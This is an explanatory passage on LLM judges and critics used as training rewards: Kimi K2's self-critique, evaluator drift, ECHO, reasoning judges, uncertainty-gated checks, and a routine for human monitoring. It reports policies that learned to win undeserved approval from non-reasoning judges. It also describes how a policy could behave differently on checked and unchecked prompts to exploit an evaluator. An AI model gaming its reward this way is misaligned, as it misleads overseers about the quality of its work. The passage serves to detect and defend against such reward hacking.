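Moonshot AI tried to get around this with Kimi K2, an openly released model with about a trillion parameters. K2 acts as the critic of its own answers while it trains. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes the process:

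1. Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on public and in-house preference data, so that it starts as a competent judge.
2. K2 writes several answers to a general prompt, such as a request for a story.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs and ranks them. It uses three sets of rubrics: one sets out the values that Moonshot wants in an assistant, one aims to prevent reward hacking, and people wrote the third for particular kinds of instruction. The critic has some freedom in how it weighs them.
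4. K2 also answers prompts that have checkers, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks with tests. The results from the checkers are used to update the critic.
5. The updates to the critic continue throughout training, so it keeps learning from the policy's latest answers.

Moonshot says in its announcement on the Kimi website that the updates keep improving the critic's accuracy "on the latest policy". This is plausible for mathematics and code, where the critic keeps getting new labels. In the technical report, Moonshot goes further and says that the process "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", which means that what the critic learns from verifiable tasks transfers to subjective ones. If K2 began giving wrong mathematical answers in a confident tone, the updates could teach the critic not to trust that tone in mathematics, but for the claim to hold, the critic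 would also have to stop trusting it in essays.

K2 did well on subjective tasks. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, it won 85.0% of comparisons with a baseline model, while Claude Opus 4 won 68.5%. In July 2025, it also ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a leaderboard based on human votes. But these results don't show how much updating the critic contributed, because none of them compares K2 with a version whose critic stayed fixed. A direct test would be to train two copies of K2, update the critic for only one, and have people compare the copies' essays.

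### How evaluators go out of date

An evaluator can become less accurate even if no policy trains against it, because newer models write different answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with answers from nine models. The older, weaker models solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42–50%. The researchers trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs of correct and incorrect answers by the same model. They applied each of three training methods to each of three starting models, producing nine judges trained on the older models' answers and nine trained on the newer models' answers.

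All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer answers than on older ones, so the drop wasn't simply because newer answers are harder to judge. Training on newer answers instead of older ones raised accuracy on the newer answers by 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised fine-tuning and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with methods that used DPO.

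A developer doesn't always need to train a new judge from scratch. The researchers continued training judges on newer answers after first training them on older ones. For two of the three starting models, the resulting judge performed within a point of one trained only on newer answers. For the third, it performed 3.3 points worse.

Judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate on unfamiliar questions than on fresh answers to questions from their training. Answers from newer models lowered accuracy less, by an average of 3.6 points. The loss on unfamiliar questions matters for K2's method because the updates give the critic practice with K2's latest answers, but only to the kinds of questions that a checker can settle.

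The study may understate how quickly an evaluator goes out of date when it serves as a reward. The newer models in the study had not trained against these judges, so their answers were not especially likely to contain mistakes the judges would miss.

### Training the critic and the policy together

Written feedback can go out of date too. In *RLAC*, for example, a frozen critic found fewer real errors as the policy trained. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduce ECHO, a method that updates the critic and the policy together:

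1. The policy attempts a task, and an external scorer gives the attempt a score.
2. The critic reads the attempt and its score, then writes eight separate criticisms.
3. The policy makes a new attempt in response to each criticism, and the scorer scores all eight.
4. GRPO updates the policy using the new scores, and the critic using the improvement in score.

The critic's reward is

*r* = ln[(1.1 − *s*_before) / (1.1 − *s*_after)],

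where the scores run from 0 to 1. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15), or 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only ln(1.00/0.95), or 0.05. The formula therefore gives the critic a reason to look for small remaining flaws once most attempts are good.

Li and colleagues tested ECHO on simulated shopping, household tasks and science experiments, and on questions that require searching for information. They had another model describe why attempts failed early, midway and late in training, and found that the most common causes changed. They also repeated the training with a frozen critic.

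| Training method | Average score, 4B policy | Average score, 7B policy | Science experiments, 4B | Science experiments, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| Frozen critic | 69.5 | 73.0 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
| ECHO | 77.9 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 85.6 |

A frozen critic was slightly worse on average than no critic, and much worse on the science experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy followed outdated or irrelevant advice. But the critic starts as the same model as the policy, so if it is frozen from the start it apparently never learns to criticise, which may explain some of the difference. The shopping results fit their explanation better, because the frozen critic helped early in training and fell behind later. Training a critic first and then freezing it would separate the two causes.

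ECHO updates the feedback during training, but the reward always comes from the external scorer. All four environments have official scoring rules. On a subjective task, the scorer would be an evaluator, and a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Judges that reason before they score

Another approach is to use a judge that is harder to mislead. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests whether a judge provides a better reward when it writes out its reasoning before scoring. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, whose scores counted as correct. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to reproduce those scores, with or without reasoning first. Three policies then trained on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge scored the results. The researchers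 could therefore measure how far a policy moved away from answers that the gold-standard judge scores highly, without collecting thousands of human ratings.

Policies trained with judges that didn't reason earned nearly the highest possible reward from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually fell. A larger judge only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With reasoning judges, the scores from the gold-standard judge kept rising. The table shows how well several judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and how the policies trained with them scored at the end of training.

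| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' final scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, trained on short reasoning (about 40 tokens) | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, trained on medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | In between |
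| 4B, trained on long reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, trained on long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

Reasoning therefore gave judges an advantage only when they learned from long reasoning written by the gold-standard judge. Agreement on the fixed test poorly predicted which judges would work as a reward. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but failed, while a 4B judge with lower agreement succeeded.

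Reasoning judges also need a lot of computing power. The researchers used as many processors to run the judge as to train the policy. Comparing answers in pairs, instead of scoring them one at a time, made training take about six times longer.

The policies had learned to win approval that they did not deserve, so their high scores are not evidence of good answers. The researchers found this out by reading the answers. An automatic benchmark would not have revealed it, because one of these policies beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A high win rate on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good writing, and K2's ranking in human votes is better evidence of its quality than its score of 85.0%.

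The reasoning judges learned by copying the gold-standard judge's reasoning, which may explain why that judge also gave undeserved approval. They probably copied its blind spots too, so a policy that exploits one judge can exploit both. Developers who use a stronger model to check a trained evaluator should preferably choose one that played no part in training the evaluator.

### Saving real checks for uncertain cases

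In machine-learning research, it is often possible to check whether a proposed change improves a model, but doing so takes a lot of computing because someone has to train the model with the change and measure the result. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict the result from a description of the existing solution and the proposed change in *Verify Less, Evolve More*. They took the labels from about 28,000 changes they had tried.

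On about 1,500 new examples, the critics predicted whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference. The 9B critic was right 60.7% of the time and the 35B critic 63.3%, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more general model. The critics had to compare the two solutions on a fixed list of criteria for each task. When the researchers let a 9B critic reason freely instead, reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%, and its analyses became shorter and more superficial.

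The researchers then used the critics to help train policies that propose ideas. Each training step produced 256 ideas, and the critic judged each one 16 times. If at least 13 judgements agreed, their verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the experiment. They compared this method with running an experiment for every idea, and allowed each method 10,000 experiments.

| | Check every idea | Check only uncertain ideas |
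|---|---|---|
| Share of ideas checked | 100% | 36.3% |
| Training steps within the budget | About 40 | About 110 |
| Score of the 9B policy (18.8 before training) | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| Score of the 35B policy (18.7 before training) | 19.3 | 24.6 |

With the same number of real checks, the critic allowed 2.75 times as many ideas to receive a reward, and both policies improved more. The comparison excludes the computing needed for the critic's 4,096 judgements per step. It also doesn't show how much the critic's mistakes reduced the improvement, which would require a 110-step run with a real check of every idea. The gains varied by subject. Nearly a third of the 9B policy's advantage came from time-series forecasting, where the 35B policy did slightly worse with the critic.

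On the researchers' test set, running real experiments only where the critic was uncertain required testing about 30% of ideas and caught about 70% of the critic's errors. If the critic's majority verdict is wrong on a third of ideas, the remaining errors make up 10% of all ideas, or about one in seven of the unchecked ones. These are errors the critic makes confidently, and they are the most useful to a policy that learns to exploit it. Also testing a random sample of the confident cases would show whether such errors are becoming more common.

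Bai and colleagues also trained the 35B policy with a frozen critic as the only source of reward. Performance generally improved over 160 steps, with no sign of the collapse seen with the non-reasoning judges. But the researchers tracked performance on only two tasks, and the critic had been trained on both. The result is encouraging for familiar tasks, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work on new ones.

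A separate experiment measured what updating a critic adds, which K2's results don't show. The critic picked ideas for another model to try on four tasks, and learned from the real results as they came in. Rewarding correct verdicts with GRPO led to better final solutions than a frozen critic in four of eight comparisons. A second method did so in all eight. It showed a copy of the critic the measured results and trained the critic to match that copy's predictions word by word. Whether updates help may therefore depend heavily on how the critic learns from the results. Each critic learned from the same task it was judging, so the experiment doesn't test whether such updates improve judgement on subjective prompts.

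### Monitoring the evaluator during training

A developer can combine prompts whose answers can be checked with human review to catch problems before they spread. The numbers in this routine are examples, and the right ones depend on how much harm a bad policy would do.

1. Include checkable prompts in every batch. With 40 per step and one answer to each, 25 steps give 1,000 answers, enough to measure the evaluator's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. Keep these prompts out of the evaluator's own training. On at least some of them, let the evaluator set the policy's reward and use the checker only for measurement. If the checker always sets the reward, the policy has nothing to gain from misleading the evaluator on these prompts, and the evaluator will look more reliable than it is elsewhere.

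2. Track wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because overall accuracy can hide a change in either. In the invented example below, the evaluator's accuracy stays at 80% while the share of incorrect answers that it approves doubles.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 80% |
| Correct answers approved | 90% | 90% |
| Incorrect answers approved | 30% | 60% |
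| Evaluator's accuracy | 80% | 80% |

3. Every 100 steps, have people read 100 randomly chosen answers to subjective prompts, plus the 20 with the highest rewards. Hide the evaluator's scores. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a problem that affects 3% of answers. For some prompts, show the reviewers an answer from an earlier version of the policy as well, in random order, and ask which is better.

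4. Read extra answers after any sudden rise in scores. In the study of reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers took as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. If the reward is the share of other answers in the same group that an answer beats, the average reward stays at one half however good or bad the answers are. The developer then has to compare the policy with a fixed model to see any change.

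5. Write down a rule for stopping before training begins. For example, pause if the share of incorrect answers approved is at least 10 points above its starting level in two checks in a row, if reviewers prefer the earlier version's answers while the evaluator's scores keep rising, or if they find the same kind of undeserved approval in three of the 100 random answers. Then return to the last version that passed, retrain the evaluator on recent answers with reliable labels, and repeat the audit before continuing.

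Requiring two bad checks in a row before stopping training avoids many false alarms. If 12 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, but the chance of two in a row is below 3%. This rule also delays the response to a real problem by one check, so training should stop immediately if the human audit finds a serious problem.

### What accuracy on checkable prompts cannot reveal

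A policy can usually tell a mathematics problem from a request for an essay, so it can learn to behave differently on each. An evaluator might stay 85% accurate on mathematics and code while its verdicts on essays get steadily worse. Updating the evaluator on checkable answers could even widen this gap, because it would correct the evaluator's mistakes on those answers but not its mistakes on essays.

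Accuracy on checkable prompts also leaves out anything the checker cannot detect. If the policy starts writing more patches that pass their tests but duplicate existing code, the evaluator can approve them all without its measured accuracy falling.

The balance of correct answers can also shift during training. Bai and colleagues suggest that as a solution improves and further improvements become rare, a critic may learn to reject nearly every idea. Its accuracy would stay high, but it would be of little use for choosing among ideas.

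Only people's verdicts on subjective answers can fill these gaps, and small audits mostly detect large failures. Suppose reviewers initially agree with 75% of the evaluator's verdicts on essays. If agreement falls to 50%, two audits of 100 answers each will almost certainly show a drop. If it falls to 65%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Audits of 400 answers would halve that error, but each would take about 67 hours at ten minutes per answer.
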